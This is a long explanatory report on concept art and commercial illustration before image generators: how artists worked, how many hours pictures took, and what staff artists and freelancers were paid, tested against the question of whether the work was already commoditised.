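# Generative image tools in commercial concept art and illustration: was the work already commoditised?

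## Concept art, commercial illustration and the meaning of "commoditised"

Concept art is the drawing and painting that settles how a film, game or other production will look before anyone builds it. Commercial illustration is pictures commissioned by clients for books, magazines, packaging, games or advertising. The two trades share software, schools and many of their people. Since 2022 both have also had to deal with image generators, models that produce a picture from a written description, a sketch or another picture.

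How much image generators changed commercial art depends partly on what the work was like before them. In *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?*, the computer scientists Newton and Dhole (2023) conclude that art was "commoditized long before the computer". They cite comic-book studios and workshops that painted landscapes for furniture stores, which ran as assembly lines where one person sketched outlines, another inked and another coloured. The American design association AIGA took nearly the opposite view in the 2009 edition of its *Use of Illustration*, telling clients that whoever hires an illustrator also buys the results of years spent developing an individual style. Each account fits some pictures, and deciding which ones requires a clear idea of what concept artists and commercial illustrators sell and what "commoditised" means.

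### What the client pays for

Concept artists are hired to make design decisions. In GamesIndustry.biz's *A brief guide to becoming a concept artist*, Pierre Armal of the studio Shiro Games describes the job as solving problems for the game's designers and for the 3D artists who model its objects, rather than making pretty drawings. His colleague Cécile Jaubert estimates that 80% of the job is designing "small things", since a game has few heroes and many ordinary objects, such as chairs. She considers a drawing good enough once a colleague can understand the design and build from it.

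Studios send much of their 3D work to outside contractors, so concept artists draw model sheets, which are close to technical drawings. Paul Scott Canavan, an art director, explains in Creative Bloq's *What is concept art?* that the sheet has to be clear to a 3D artist who has never spoken to its maker and may not share a language with them. The same article describes how Ibrahim Idris gave the hero of *Tales of Kenzera: Zau* a long scarf, and the animation lead told him to cut it above the knee because it deformed badly in 3D. Motionographer's *Keeping Visual Storytelling Alive* notes that a design that is wrong on paper will still be wrong in 3D. Changing a drawing costs less than changing a finished 3D character, which is most of the economic case for having concept artists.

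An illustrator sells the picture itself. CG Spectrum's *Difference between concept art and illustration* gives the example of a castle, where a concept artist has to consider what lies behind the outer walls because someone may have to build it, while an illustrator can ignore it. Luisa Preissler, interviewed in 2013 for SAE Magazine's *Concept Art*, says the audience sees the illustration in a book or on a trading card but usually never sees the concept art. The illustrator's client normally gets a licence with the picture. In the arrangement that the British Copyright Council's *Illustrations* describes, the illustrator keeps the copyright and permits a particular use, such as a book cover, for a fixed period and territory.

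The trading-card game *Magic: The Gathering* employs both concept artists and illustrators, which makes the division of labour easy to see. In *Dominaria Retrospective*, its former art director Mark Winters describes a "concept push" for the 2018 card set *Dominaria*. The company brought in seven artists for several weeks and gave them a 65-page document about the fictional world. Winters wanted ideas from them, not attractive paintings. One artist dressed a warrior people in leather like an armourer's apron, which became part of their look. Another artist and a 3D modeller spent months on a single flying ship so that later artists would all paint the same ship.

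Winters commissioned the cards only after that, in waves of roughly 150 pictures. Magali Villeneuve, who paints such cards, describes the illustrator's side of the process in Millenium's *Creating a Card with Wizards of the Coast*. She gets a brief (the client's description of the picture wanted) that gives the setting, the character and the mood. For one card, it simply told her to show the character in all her glory. She also gets a visual bible of around 300 pages of concept art, which helps illustrators working separately make pictures that look like they belong to the same world.

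Concept art and commercial illustration sometimes overlap. Villeneuve does both jobs. Winters had three paintings made to show the marketing team the mood of the set, and all three ended up printed on cards. Canavan says that much of what the public takes for concept art, such as the painting on a game's loading screen, is "key art", which sits somewhere between the two trades. The distinction depends on how the client uses the picture.

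Neither concept art nor commercial illustration is safer from image generators in every respect. The generators are very good at making a picture look finished, and finish is a large part of what an illustrator delivers. A concept artist's colleagues need something else, and a lovely generated castle gives them little help if nobody has designed what is behind its walls. But early concept art also tolerates a lot of mess. Canavan calls it "often very ugly", and artists often make it by photobashing, which means blending and painting over cut-up photographs. A flawed generated image could pass at that stage when it would never pass on a book cover.

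### What an image generator does

The user of an image generator describes a picture in words, or uploads a rough sketch or an existing image to work from, and the software returns one or more finished-looking images. Often none of them is right, so the user rewords the description or asks for a change to the closest image, and repeats this until one is usable or the user gives up. The user still chooses among the images but doesn't need to draw. These tools reached the general public over a few months in 2022. Midjourney opened its public test version in July, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download in August, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 in September.

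The tools of late 2026 do much more. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on November 4, the company's current model keeps characters, products and brand details consistent during editing and can turn a still picture into a short looping animation. At low quality, it can produce an image in as little as six seconds. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, though that number includes jokes and birthday cards as well as work a client would have paid for. Of these abilities, consistency probably matters most to working artists, because early generators tended to give a character a new face in every picture, which made them useless for model sheets and little better for children's books.

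### Four tests

A good is commoditised when sellers offer it as a standard item, so that buyers choose by price and can swap one supplier for another. (This is different from being for sale at all, which commissioned pictures have been for centuries.) For concept art and illustration the idea breaks down into four tests:

1. The methods are standard, and people teach them openly.
2. Buyers can swap one supplier for another.
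3. The price follows the market and not the artist's name.
4. Newcomers can enter easily.

A kind of work can meet one of these criteria but not another, so it will usually have been commoditised only in some respects.

Schools teach the methods openly. *Concept artist (Games)*, from the British training body ScreenSkills, lists school and college qualifications that lead towards the job, plus degrees in games art. Jaubert calls Photoshop the industry standard and names five other programs a beginner might try. But the test has to apply to the skill the client is buying, and games studios don't mainly pay for the drawing that a Photoshop course teaches. Armal advises beginners to keep building a "visual library" by reading, watching films and playing games, which is good advice but very hard to standardise.

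Clients commonly substituted one illustrator for another well before 2022. *How to commission an illustrator*, a buyers' guide online by 2021, advises clients turned down by a star to ask the star to suggest others "in the same vein" who are less busy or less expensive. It also advises against asking the substitute to imitate the star, a request that AIGA calls unethical and in some cases illegal. In Britain, though, copyright does not protect a style, as the British Copyright Council notes, so it was largely professional custom that kept clients from ordering lookalikes. That custom has little influence on clients who use an image generator on their own.

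How easily one artist can replace another also varies from picture to picture, even for a single buyer. Tom Jenkot, another *Magic* art director, told Gizmodo's James Whitbrook about commissioning new art for well-known old cards in one set. He first thought of giving five sword cards to Mark Zug, who had painted the original two. In the end five different artists painted them, and Jenkot was glad of it. For another card in the same set, he kept Jason Chan's existing picture because he didn't think anyone could outdo it.

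The price test is easy to misread. When an agency such as the one behind Dutch Uncle's *A Guide to Commissioning Illustration* says that cost depends on the artist's reputation, on complexity and on the breadth of the licence, the word "reputation" is an obvious sign of a trade that is not commoditised. The licence is a less obvious one. A baker pays the same for flour whether the bread goes to one village or to the whole European Union, while an illustrator's client pays more for the wider use. Sellers can only charge that way if the buyer has no equivalent picture to hand from someone who charges a flat fee. Royalty-free images, ready-made pictures that a buyer can reuse without paying each time, come much closer to flour. AIGA disliked them and thought them fit mainly for decoration. (The same guide calls commissioned illustration "a value-added commodity", so the trade itself used the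 word pretty loosely.)

The price of a concept artist's work is usually a wage or a contract rate. *Concept artist*, a profile from the British careers service Prospects, puts typical freelance contracts at between two weeks and three months. The test of whether the work is commoditised is whether a studio pays the going rate for any competent artist or pays extra for a particular one.

Ease of entry causes the most confusion, because a job can attract many applicants whether or not the skill is scarce. GamesIndustry.biz reports that a single concept art post can draw hundreds of applicants, but ScreenSkills says people usually arrive from other jobs in a studio's art department. Some companies hire juniors but expect them to have the skills already, and apprenticeships in concept art are unlikely to be available. If most of the applicants could do the job and there are too few posts, entry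 is easy in the sense that matters, and one would expect the pay to be poor. If most of them could not, the skill is still scarce and the number of applicants shows only that the job is popular.

By these tests, the assembly lines Newton and Dhole describe look like a narrower case than their phrase suggests. The studios had standard methods and interchangeable workers, and they signed the result with an arbitrary worker's name or an invented one. But people who bought comics presumably still wanted a particular comic, so only the labour was commoditised. A concept artist drawing chairs inside a large games studio could well be in the same position, while an illustrator whom a client seeks out by name is clearly not. Newton and Dhole argue by historical analogy and say the question needs empirical evidence.

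### Two claims about what the tools do

The first claim is that image generators lower the bar by letting people without the training once needed produce work that clients will accept. Newton and Dhole put this strongly, writing that a piece that might have taken a professional days "can be done with a handful of suggested words by almost anyone". They see benefit as well as harm in this, since "almost anyone" includes people whose disabilities keep them from drawing.

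The rival claim is that generators accelerate the work, so the same trained people do it in fewer hours. Newton and Dhole come nearest to this claim when they compare generators to film cameras, which are sophisticated but make no films until somebody uses them. But the still camera is also a tool, and it let many people who could never have painted a portrait make one. Calling the generator a tool therefore doesn't establish that trained people will be the ones using it.

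The two claims lead to different expectations:

| | Lowering the bar | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Untrained people join in, including clients who used to commission | The same trained artists |
| Hours per picture | Fall most for the untrained, who could not do the job before in any number of hours | Fall for trained artists |
| Prices | Fall towards what a newcomer will accept, so training earns less of a premium | Fall only as far as competition makes artists pass on the hours they save |
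| Number employed | More people make pictures; fewer make a living from it, unless demand grows a lot | Falls if clients order as many pictures as before; holds or rises if they order many more |

The last row depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is how strongly the quantity bought rises when the price falls. Under either claim, a large enough rise in orders could keep everyone in work.

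Falling prices and lost jobs fit both columns, so a drop in illustrators' incomes alone is weak evidence for one claim over the other. The claims differ in the row about who does the work, specifically whether the person who now delivers the picture could have delivered it in 2021. This is hard to measure because a marketing manager who makes a brochure picture sends no invoice and isn't counted as a working artist.

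If the trade was already easy to enter before 2022, image generators could do little to make it easier, and their main effect on the work should be speed. Some of this work may already have been a commodity, but that is no comfort to the people who were doing it, because a buyer who never cared which artist supplied a picture may not care much if no artist did. The most commoditised work would then be the first that artists lose, even though the generators had hardly changed who could do it.

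Both claims can also be right about different pictures. Online publications had largely moved away from freelance artists by the time generators appeared, as Newton and Dhole note, and several were soon trying Dall-E and Midjourney for the art beside their articles. A writer who makes that kind of picture benefits from a lower barrier to entry. A model sheet for an outside 3D contractor still needs someone who knows how a character's joints move and where its scarf will catch, so the likelier gain there is that a trained person works faster. Both can happen within a single job, as when a game's director prompts a generator for rough ideas for a harbour town and the concept artist then works out which of them could be built.

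## How concept art was made before image generators, and how long it took

How many hours an image generator can save an artist depends on how artists spent their time before. The marketing picture for *Dragon Bones*, a 2018 update to the online fantasy game *The Elder Scrolls Online*, is a useful example because its painter has explained nearly every decision in it. Slominski (2019) described his work at ZeniMax Online Studios to other game developers in a conference talk, *Illustrating Tamriel*. The picture is key art, so it went through most of the stages that concept art and illustration share.

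### One commission, from brief to handover

Slominski's art director briefed him with an overview of the new content and some ideas for moments worth showing. In the story, a necromancer has found the bones of an ancient dragon and wants to bring it back to life, and the players have to stop him. Slominski worked out that the picture had to show that the skeleton is alive, that the heroes are shocked to find that out, that the necromancer is behind it, and that the dragon is enormous. He couldn't change the other requirements. The marketing department wanted every picture to include figures that players could imagine being, and the executives wouldn't accept main characters with their backs to the viewer.

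Film artists may start with only a loose summary of what the client wants. Failes (2022) interviewed people from seven visual-effects studios for *How Internal Art Departments Help to Shape the VFX Story*. One of them, Daniel Matthews of Trixter, said that a supervisor reduces the client's wishes to a short, open version so that the artists can try many ideas and get the bad ones out of the way.

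Next the artist gathers references, meaning photographs and objects to study. Slominski photographs himself in each pose, since he already knows the mood he wants and would otherwise have to explain it to someone else. Illustrators at Riot Games, the company behind *League of Legends*, also take their own reference photographs. *Making a Splash with Reference Photos* (Riot Games, 2017) describes how they bought an orange umbrella for a beach picture and discovered that light passing through it tinted everything underneath, which the painter then included. Taking the photographs is plain execution, but somebody has to notice what is useful in them. Mujia Liao's team at the studio Pixomondo needed a muddy desert planet for *The Mandalorian*, and photographs of deserts lacked the detail, so they used melting snow on a bluff in Toronto as their reference for the mud.

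Artists then draw thumbnails, small rough sketches that try out arrangements of shapes. Toni Justamante Jacobs, one of the working artists whose accounts Kontkanen (2021) collected in *Using 3D Techniques in Video Game Concept Art*, puts the usual number at 50 or more. Slominski drew far fewer for *Dragon Bones* but changed them a lot, and most of the design work in the finished painting happened in these line drawings. In his first developed sketch, the heroes sneak up on the necromancer. The art director wanted them to have more to do, so in the next one they rob a vault while the dragon wakes above them. The necromancer was too hard to notice in that sketch, so Slominski gave him a more commanding position, and in a further sketch dropped the robbery and had the heroes corner him. The figures were all still bald and nearly naked, which kept Slominski from fussing over costume.

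The client chooses the direction. At ZeniMax the art director and the other executives could each veto a sketch. They could also reject the whole batch, and Slominski sometimes drew three rounds before they approved a sketch. Usually they approved one and asked for changes. More concept art gets thrown away. Feng Zhu, who has worked on *Transformers* and *Star Wars*, estimates in ImagineFX's *How To Succeed As A Concept Artist* (2019) that one image in ten goes on to the next round of production.

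Artists can make tonal and colour studies before or after that choice. Slominski puts rough light and colour on every sketch before the executives see it, because a composition that works as a line drawing can fail in colour. He gave the necromancer's magic and the dragon's eyes the same cool glow, which shows the viewer who controls the dragon. Jennifer Wuestling, whose work appears in Riot Games' *Little Demon Tristana* (2019), tried out colours after her team had picked a sketch. The character had cool blue hair, so they chose a warm scheme to make it stand out. Wuestling then fixed the composition, lighting and anatomy while the picture was still small, and started the full-size painting only after the team had approved that version.

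The rest of the work is mostly execution. Wuestling separates skin, clothes, horns and hair into layers so she can change one without damaging another. She paints from large areas down to small ones, leaving the freckles and the jacket's zip until near the end. Slominski calls this phase "a rather mechanical exercise", though it takes most of his time. His art director prefers realism and detail to speed, and wants the painting large enough for other teams to cut smaller pictures out of it.

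The work after approval isn't purely mechanical, however. After the executives approved *Dragon Bones*, Slominski put a torch in one hero's hand to justify a warm light, and lowered the necromancer's arm to make room for the dragon's head. Late changes can also be much bigger. For another update, *Horns of the Reach*, the executives picked a sketch of a ritual with no player characters in it, then asked him to add some. The additions more than doubled the area he had to paint and took up evenings and weekends. Most of the social media posts used a crop that restored his original composition.

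Finally, the concept artist makes drawings for the people who will build the design. A turnaround shows an object from several sides, a callout enlarges a detail, and a cutaway shows the inside of part of a building. The turnaround saves a 3D artist from guessing at hidden parts, but it can take a lot of time, according to Resolution Games' *From Sketching to Rendering*. Making these sheets often exposes problems in the design. Lukas Kuhn, a concept artist whom Kontkanen interviewed, says a flat drawing can contain an optical illusion, which leaves the modeller to redesign the object so that it can exist in three dimensions. That can be expensive, since Matt Rhodes of the studio BioWare says a single character model that is ready to animate costs $40,000 to $60,000.

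### The methods that had already cut the hours

Film concept artists used to paint by hand. On 31 January 1975 Ralph McQuarrie painted two robots leaving an escape pod for the film that became *Star Wars*. The Lucas Museum lists the painting, *Artoo and Threepio leave the pod in the desert*, as acrylic and gouache on illustration board. The image is about 16 inches wide. According to DailyArt Magazine, when George Lucas couldn't put what he wanted into words, he would point to a McQuarrie painting and tell the crew to "do it like this".

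Industrial Light & Magic (ILM), the visual-effects company that Lucas's film made famous, kept an art department from then on. *Designing Worlds and Crafting Stories with the ILM Art Department* (Stobie, 2025) is the company's own history of the department, told mostly through its creative director, David Nakabayashi. The model shop used the department's drawings to work out what it would have to build, so they helped with budgets as well as the look of a film. ILM was altering photographs in Photoshop by the time of *Death Becomes Her* (1992), for which Doug Chiang drew a broken neck onto images of Meryl Streep.

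Digital painting arrived around the same time. In 1995 the animation studio DreamWorks commissioned Craig Mullins to make development paintings for *The Prince of Egypt*, and Schoolism's *Craig Mullins* records that he used Photoshop. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Man Who Paints with a Computer* (2021) describes a flood of superficial "photo-illustrations" and the bitter complaints of many illustrators that machine-made art was lifeless. Digital painting saved time mainly because artists could fix mistakes quickly, moving a figure or shifting all the colours without starting again.

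Photobashing took hold at ILM in 2003, with the first *Pirates of the Caribbean* film. The director, Gore Verbinski, liked the department's drawings but told the artists, "Don't give me a pencil sketch." He wanted to see what his cursed pirates would look like in the film. Aaron McBride photographed beef, turkey and salmon jerky in search of convincing dried flesh, chose the turkey, and combined it with a plastic skull and costumes. Nakabayashi remembers everyone copying McBride afterwards, and says that "all of a sudden, everything had to be photoreal".

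Games artists resisted photobashing for a while. Eddie Visser, now creative director of Atomhawk, a studio that makes art for other companies, moved into games in 2002. In Atomhawk's *The rise of rapid technology and how it challenges outsourcing*, he remembers asking a concept artist why he was so opposed to photobashing. The artist replied that it was "a film industry thing, we don't do it in games". A concept picture for the 2009 game *Uncharted 2* has textures copied straight from photographs and a figure whose maker drew one half and mirrored it. A later post by a developer on Game Developer calls photobashing standard in most big-budget western studios, though the writer still insisted, in capitals, that readers stop calling it cheating.

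The 3D paintover spread over much the same years. McBride experimented with 3D on a *Star Wars* film in 2005 and relied on it for the machine that dresses the hero of *Iron Man* (2008). He lacked the skills for mechanical drawing, so he built the moving panels in 3D to see how they worked. In games, level designers often start with a "graybox", a rough version of a place in plain blocks, and give the concept artist a screenshot to paint over, so the perspective and scale are already right.

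Some artists resisted 3D too, and Kuhn avoided it for as long as he could. By 2021 he was lighting his models carefully and often spending only one or two hours painting over the result, mostly to add chips and cracks that would have been tedious to model. The software had also become cheaper. Kuhn uses Blender, which is free, and Ubisoft's animation studio announced in 2019 that it would adopt the program.

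Artists also save some of the building work by "kitbashing", which means making new models out of ready-made parts. By 2021 they could buy a whole lunar base as a package, or take scanned rocks and surfaces from online libraries. (They also buy digital brushes, including some that paint foliage in a single stroke.) Kontkanen warns that everyone may end up with the same parts, and that an artist who bought no commercial licence may not own the result.

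Reuse is harder to date, because artists have always kept old sketches. Thomas Scholes, the subject of Rock Paper Shotgun's *Immaculate Conception*, once spent a month painting a stock of props to paste into later pictures, and he combined about a dozen of his earlier paintings into one new scene. He builds such a library as fast as he can when working for clients. Miguel Nogueira built a similar library of 3D materials at Frictional Games, as he describes in *How I Deliver Concept Art 300% Faster, without AI*. Each material, such as obsidian or rusty metal, took him 10 to 30 minutes to make. He made around 30 for each environment, which he could then drag onto any new object.

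Nogueira's "300%" figure needs some caution, partly because he uses it to sell his services. He says the library saved at most half an hour per object, and he was designing four or five objects a day, so it saved him at most two to two and a half hours a day. On an eight-hour day, that would raise output by about a quarter to a third. If his overall figure is even roughly right, most of the gain came from rendering 3D models instead of painting each object by hand.

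### Whether the shortcuts made everything look alike

The concept designer Ben Mauro made the strongest complaint against photobashing in 2015. He granted that it saves a great deal of time, but argued that starting from photographs of existing things leaves little room for inventing new ones, and he thought it led to "lazy designs". The worry applies even more to kits, because artists who use the same kit start from the same parts, while photobashers tend to pick different photographs.

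Artists often answer the charge of cheating by appealing to history. One of the Riot illustrators points out that Renaissance painters hired people to hold a pose for hours and copied them, and Kontkanen mentions that Federico Barocci made small costumed figures of wax and clay to work from. This is a good answer to that charge, but it doesn't address Mauro's complaint, because Barocci and his rivals weren't all buying the same figures.

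Scholes's better reply is to reuse only what he painted himself. He avoids photographs because he wants control over colour, texture and the amount of detail, and the reused pieces match because they are all his own work. Eduardo Peña, interviewed by Motionographer, starts from 3D layouts, then paints over them or adds photographs to give each image "a handcrafted quality". The *Game Developer* post argues instead that familiarity can be the goal. *The Division* is set in an abandoned New York, and players have to recognise Times Square when they walk into it.

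Mauro seems right about work that has to invent something, but less so about mood paintings of real places. The tools were only part of the cause, though. McBride's technique was a response to Verbinski's demand for photographic realism. Slominski learned from rejections that his executives expected a group of three heroes of different races, with equipment from different player classes, and an artist painting entirely by hand would have had to meet the same expectation. The rule against showing characters from behind was meant to avoid a cliché, since heroic backs had become so common in game marketing.

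### How many hours a picture took

Few artists seem to have published timesheets, so most of the figures are recollections or estimates. The fantasy illustrator Christopher Burdett gave an unusually complete, stage-by-stage estimate on his blog in 2012. A member of an illustrators' forum gave some figures in a reply to robgale in *How long do you spend on a painting*, and mentioned taking more than 40 hours per painting when new to digital work. Nogueira gives a range for simplified paintings in *How to Create Better Concept Art By Painting Less Details*. The range in *How Long Does Concept Art Take to Create?* comes from Pixune, a studio that sells concept art. Of these sources, only ModDB's *How we spent two weeks to create a concept art* follows a single concept painting from start to finish, a landscape for the game *Frozen Flame*.

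| Picture | Time for one | Number in a 40-hour week | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object design with several 3D views (Nogueira) | About 2 hours | 20–25 | Recollection, one artist |
| Concept painting with simplified detail (Nogueira) | 1–4 hours | 10–40 | Estimate, one artist |
| Environment painting (Trent Kaniuga, in Kontkanen) | 7–8 hours | 5 | Estimate, one artist |
| Environment painting for *Frozen Flame* (ModDB) | 2 weeks | Half a picture | Developer's account of one job |
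| Concept art of any kind (Pixune) | 1–10 days | Half to 5 | Seller's range |
| Character illustration, no setting (forum reply) | About 10 hours | 4 | Estimate, one artist |
| The same with a setting (forum reply) | 20–30 hours | 1–2 | Estimate, one artist |
| Fantasy illustration (Burdett) | 11–32 hours | 1–3 | Estimate, one artist |
| *League of Legends* promotional illustration (Riot Games) | 4–6 weeks | Less than one | Illustrator's estimate, calendar time |
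| *Elder Scrolls Online* key art (Slominski) | About 8 weeks | Less than one | Recollection, calendar time |

None of these figures is strictly a measurement. The *Frozen Flame* figure comes closest because it refers to one particular picture, but it too is calendar time. The weekly numbers are the output the hours would allow, and few people work that steadily. Burdett, who had a full-time day job, aimed for one to three finished paintings a month.

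Even allowing for a lot of error, production times varied widely. A studio could get 20 object designs in the week that an illustrator spent on one or two detailed scenes. One tool is unlikely to have the same effect on both kinds of work.

Burdett and Slominski give similar estimates of how the time divides between preparation and painting. Slominski spends two to three weeks planning and about six weeks painting, so painting takes between two thirds and three quarters of the time. Burdett allows one to two hours for reference photographs, one to three hours for thumbnails, one to three hours for the pencil drawing and one to three days for the painting. Assuming an eight-hour day, painting takes about three quarters of that time.

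Concept artists divide their hours differently. Suppose a game studio wants a painting of a quarry with wooden walkways, roughly what the *Frozen Flame* picture shows, and the level designers have already built a graybox. The artist spends an hour and a half on references and two hours on thumbnails, the middle of Burdett's ranges. The art director takes half an hour to choose a thumbnail. Painting over the graybox, including colour, takes seven and a half hours at Kaniuga's pace. Kaniuga says he may make other versions and alterations the next day, which would add about half a day. The half-hour and the half-day are guesses.

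| Stage | Fantasy illustration (Burdett's midpoints) | Environment painting (worked example) |
|---|---|---|
| References | 1.5 hours (7%) | 1.5 hours (10%) |
| Thumbnails | 2 hours (9%) | 2 hours (13%) |
| Choosing a direction | No figure | 0.5 hours (3%) |
| Detailed drawing | 2 hours (9%) | The graybox replaces most of it |
| Final painting | 16 hours (74%) | 7.5 hours (48%) |
| Versions and alterations | No figure | 4 hours (26%) |
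| Total | 21.5 hours | 15.5 hours |

An artist who gets the brief on Monday morning could therefore have an approved painting by the end of Tuesday. A tool that did the final painting instantly and changed nothing else would cut the environment painting from 15.5 hours to 8, about twice as fast, and the fantasy illustration from 21.5 hours to 5.5, nearly four times as fast. If the concept artist already has a lit 3D model, as Kuhn often does, and needs only an hour and a half to paint over it, the whole job takes 9.5 hours and the tool would save less than a sixth of that.

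These sums leave out a lot, including the thumbnails and alternative versions a generator can produce, which might save a concept artist more time than it saves on the finish. The illustrator's estimate also leaves out revisions, so the illustrator's gain is probably too high. The general pattern still looks as sound as the estimates. By 2022, photobashing and 3D had already removed many of the finishing hours from concept art, while illustrators whose clients wanted a polished painting still spent most of their time on the polish.

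The real quarry took Fyodor Buldakov two weeks, about five times as long as the imaginary one. He also started from blocks in Blender and painted over them. Part of the difference may be that he was doing other work as well, but he spent much of the middle of the job trying out positions for the buildings, walkways and trees, and removing some of them, even though the thumbnail had been approved.

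### Which steps anyone could learn

The first test of commoditisation is whether methods are standard and openly taught, and the tools largely passed it. Film studios relied on Photoshop, as games studios did. James Clyne of ILM told Failes that it was probably the dominant program, alongside various 3D programs, and Martin Macrae of the studio Framestore named Photoshop and Blender. Beginners could learn Photoshop and Blender from free videos or cheap online courses. Techniques such as setting up perspective from a 3D base, blending in photographs, separating a picture into layers and laying out a turnaround also pass the test.

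The order of work was less standard. Macrae said there were no set ways to get things done, and Kontkanen compares an artist who builds nearly everything in 3D with another who makes a rough model and paints the details by hand. This makes little difference to the client, since either artist can deliver a usable image. Phoebe Herring, one of the artists Kontkanen cites, said clients aren't interested in waiting while designers "lay out all of their vanishing points by hand".

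The steps that were hard to standardise were those where someone had to work out what something should look like or how it should work. For *Star Wars: The Last Jedi*, Clyne had to design a bomber that made sense in space, and proposed dropping the bombs down a vertical shaft. The director, Rian Johnson, liked the idea but wanted proof that it would work, so the team spent weeks on drawings and models. McBride's turkey jerky is a smaller example, since any competent photobasher could have blended the jerky onto the skull once somebody had thought of it.

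Dry design work needs this kind of judgment too. Feng Zhu says about 90% of a concept artist's work is dry, such as deciding how a spaceship's landing gear folds out and where the buttons go in a cockpit. A studio can't buy these designs ready-made, because the landing gear has to fit that particular ship. Nogueira thinks functional design needs an artist, but concedes that a generator could handle chairs and uninventive objects that fill out a scene. He adds that a photo from Google Images could too, which suggests that the design of those objects, at least, was close to a commodity before generators appeared.

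Several concept artists interviewed by a magazine in 2018, including Houston Sharp and Alix Branwyn, said plenty of 3D concept artists couldn't draw or paint. They saw this as a weakness, because such artists struggled when asked for a quick sketch or a particular mood. In 2020 Kaniuga predicted that within five to ten years some concept artists might hardly be able to draw at all, and he thought they would be sculpting in virtual reality headsets.

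## What the work cost before 2022, and who was paid to do it

Before 2022, artists with similar training earned very different amounts depending on who bought their work. A qualified designer at a unionised Los Angeles animation studio made at least $2,126 a week in late 2021. A publisher of role-playing games could buy a full-page colour painting, which might take an artist half a week, for a few hundred dollars. Low pay doesn't prove that a trade is commoditised, since people also accept it for work they enjoy. The way buyers and artists set the price matters more, as does how easily the buyer could have hired someone else.

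### Staff wages in animation and games

Animation studios call their concept art "visual development". In the wage scales of the Animation Guild (2022), the union for Hollywood's animation artists, the minimum for a qualified visual development artist at Warner Bros. was $2,064 a week in 2020–21 and $2,126 in 2021–22. Background artists, layout artists and model designers had the same minimum. Artists new to the grade started about 6% lower and reached the full rate after a year, but the minimum was otherwise the same for everyone with the same job title.

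The Animation Guild's *2015 wage survey* (2015) gives a median of $1,981.82 a week for visual development artists and $2,312.50 for art directors. According to the full results, *2015 TAG Wage Survey* (2015), 30% of the members who received the questionnaire replied (1,293 of 4,282). The union minimum rose by 3% a year from 2020 to 2023. If it had risen as fast before that, the 2015 minimum would have been between $1,730 and $1,780, and the median visual development artist would have earned 11% to 15% more than that. This is a fairly small premium, although a median doesn't show what the most sought-after artists earned.

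Few games studios had union contracts, so the wages they paid are harder to trace. The closest official American figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022* gives a median of $98,950 a year for special effects artists and animators, a tenth of whom earned $52,660 or less. The category covers people who make effects and animation for games, films and commercials, so it reflects the pay of concept artists' colleagues better than their own.

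The union wage also gives a rough cost per picture. At Miguel Nogueira's pace of 20 to 25 object designs a week, each design would cost a studio $85 to $106 in wages. An environment painting at Trent Kaniuga's pace of about one a day would cost roughly $425. Studios also pay for the drawings they reject. If only one image in ten goes on to the next round, as Feng Zhu estimates, each object design that advances costs about $1,000 in wages, not counting expenses such as desks and health insurance.

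### What one picture earned

Freelance illustrators are usually paid per picture, and *Magic: The Gathering* artists have long talked about their fees. In Star City Games' *I’m Sitting Here With A Check For $140,000*, Ed Beard recalls turning down a 1993 offer of $50 a card plus fifty shares because he thought the game would flop.

By 1996 the painter Donato Giancola was getting $1,000 for his first card. He writes in Muddy Colors' *Pricing, Aftermarket, and Secondary Market Artist Compensation* that he got $1,000 again for a card commissioned in 2023, which he works out to be worth $516 in 1996 money. To match the first fee, the publisher, Wizards of the Coast, would have had to pay him about $1,940. Most of the loss came before image generators. Going by the US consumer price index, $1,000 in 2021 was already worth only about $580 in 1996 money. (Wizards raised the base rate to $1,250 in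 2024.)

This seems to conflict with *Magic* (Pavelec, 2014), which reported that Wizards was raising its pay for card art "across the board". Pavelec published it on a website he founded so that freelance illustrators could rate their clients. One possible explanation is that the rise lifted lower fees but not Giancola's, which may already have been higher than most. EN World's *A Guide to RPG Freelance Rates* repeats a Reddit estimate that the average *Magic* artist made $400 to $600 a card and well-known names up to triple that. Giancola also took no new commissions from Wizards between 2010 and 2017, because he thought the fees exploitative.

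Giancola went back partly because two of his friends had become art directors there, and partly because he could sell the paintings afterwards. He says original card art sold for a couple of hundred dollars in the late 1990s, and later for $2,000 to $10,000 or more. A well-known oil painter could therefore earn several times the fee from a card. Someone who worked digitally had no original to sell, so their pay was much closer to the fee.

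Role-playing games paid less. Steve Jackson Games, a role-playing publisher, listed rates on its website of $150 for a full page and $75 for a half page of interior art, with the company buying all rights. In a forum thread, *Contract prices for marketing, writing, editing, art?*, one participant quoted the Graphic Artists Guild's range of $500 to $1,500 for a full page in colour, then added that most role-playing artists were lucky to get a tenth of such rates. EN World's writer typically saw quotes of $200 to $500, about a third of the Guild's range, so "a tenth" looks exaggerated, at least for colour.

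Magazine fees were often no higher. Format's *Illustration Jobs* lists what individual magazines paid for a single picture. *Copyright contracts and earnings of visual creators* (Kretschmer, Singh and colleagues, 2011) draws on a survey and group interviews with working artists in Britain in 2010. One illustrator said the average magazine fee was about £200, for which the client called on Monday, wanted a rough on Wednesday and the final picture on Friday. In 2012 *The New York Times* invited cartoonists to send in finished, original cartoons each week, and would choose and pay for only one. Columbia Journalism Review's *Drawing the News Ain't Easy* (2012) quotes the reply of R.J. Matson, the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*'s cartoonist, who considered the offer an insult.

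| Picture | Year | Fee | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Magic* card, first offer to Ed Beard | 1993 | $50 plus fifty shares | Star City Games |
| *Magic* card by Donato Giancola | 1996 and 2023 | $1,000 | Muddy Colors |
| *Magic* card, average artist | About 2018 | $400–600 | EN World |
| Role-playing book, full page in colour | About 2018 | $200–500 | EN World |
| Role-playing book, full page | Undated | $150, all rights | Steve Jackson Games |
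| Cover of *Analog*, a science fiction magazine | About 2018 | $1,200 | EN World |
| Cover of *Clarkesworld*, another | About 2018 | $250 | EN World |
| *The New Yorker*, quarter page in colour | 2012 | $500 | Format |
| *Today's Parent*, a Canadian magazine | 2015 | $210 | Format |
| *The New York Times*, weekly cartoon | 2012 | $250, winner only | Columbia Journalism Review |
| British magazine illustration | 2010 | About £200 | Kretschmer and colleagues |

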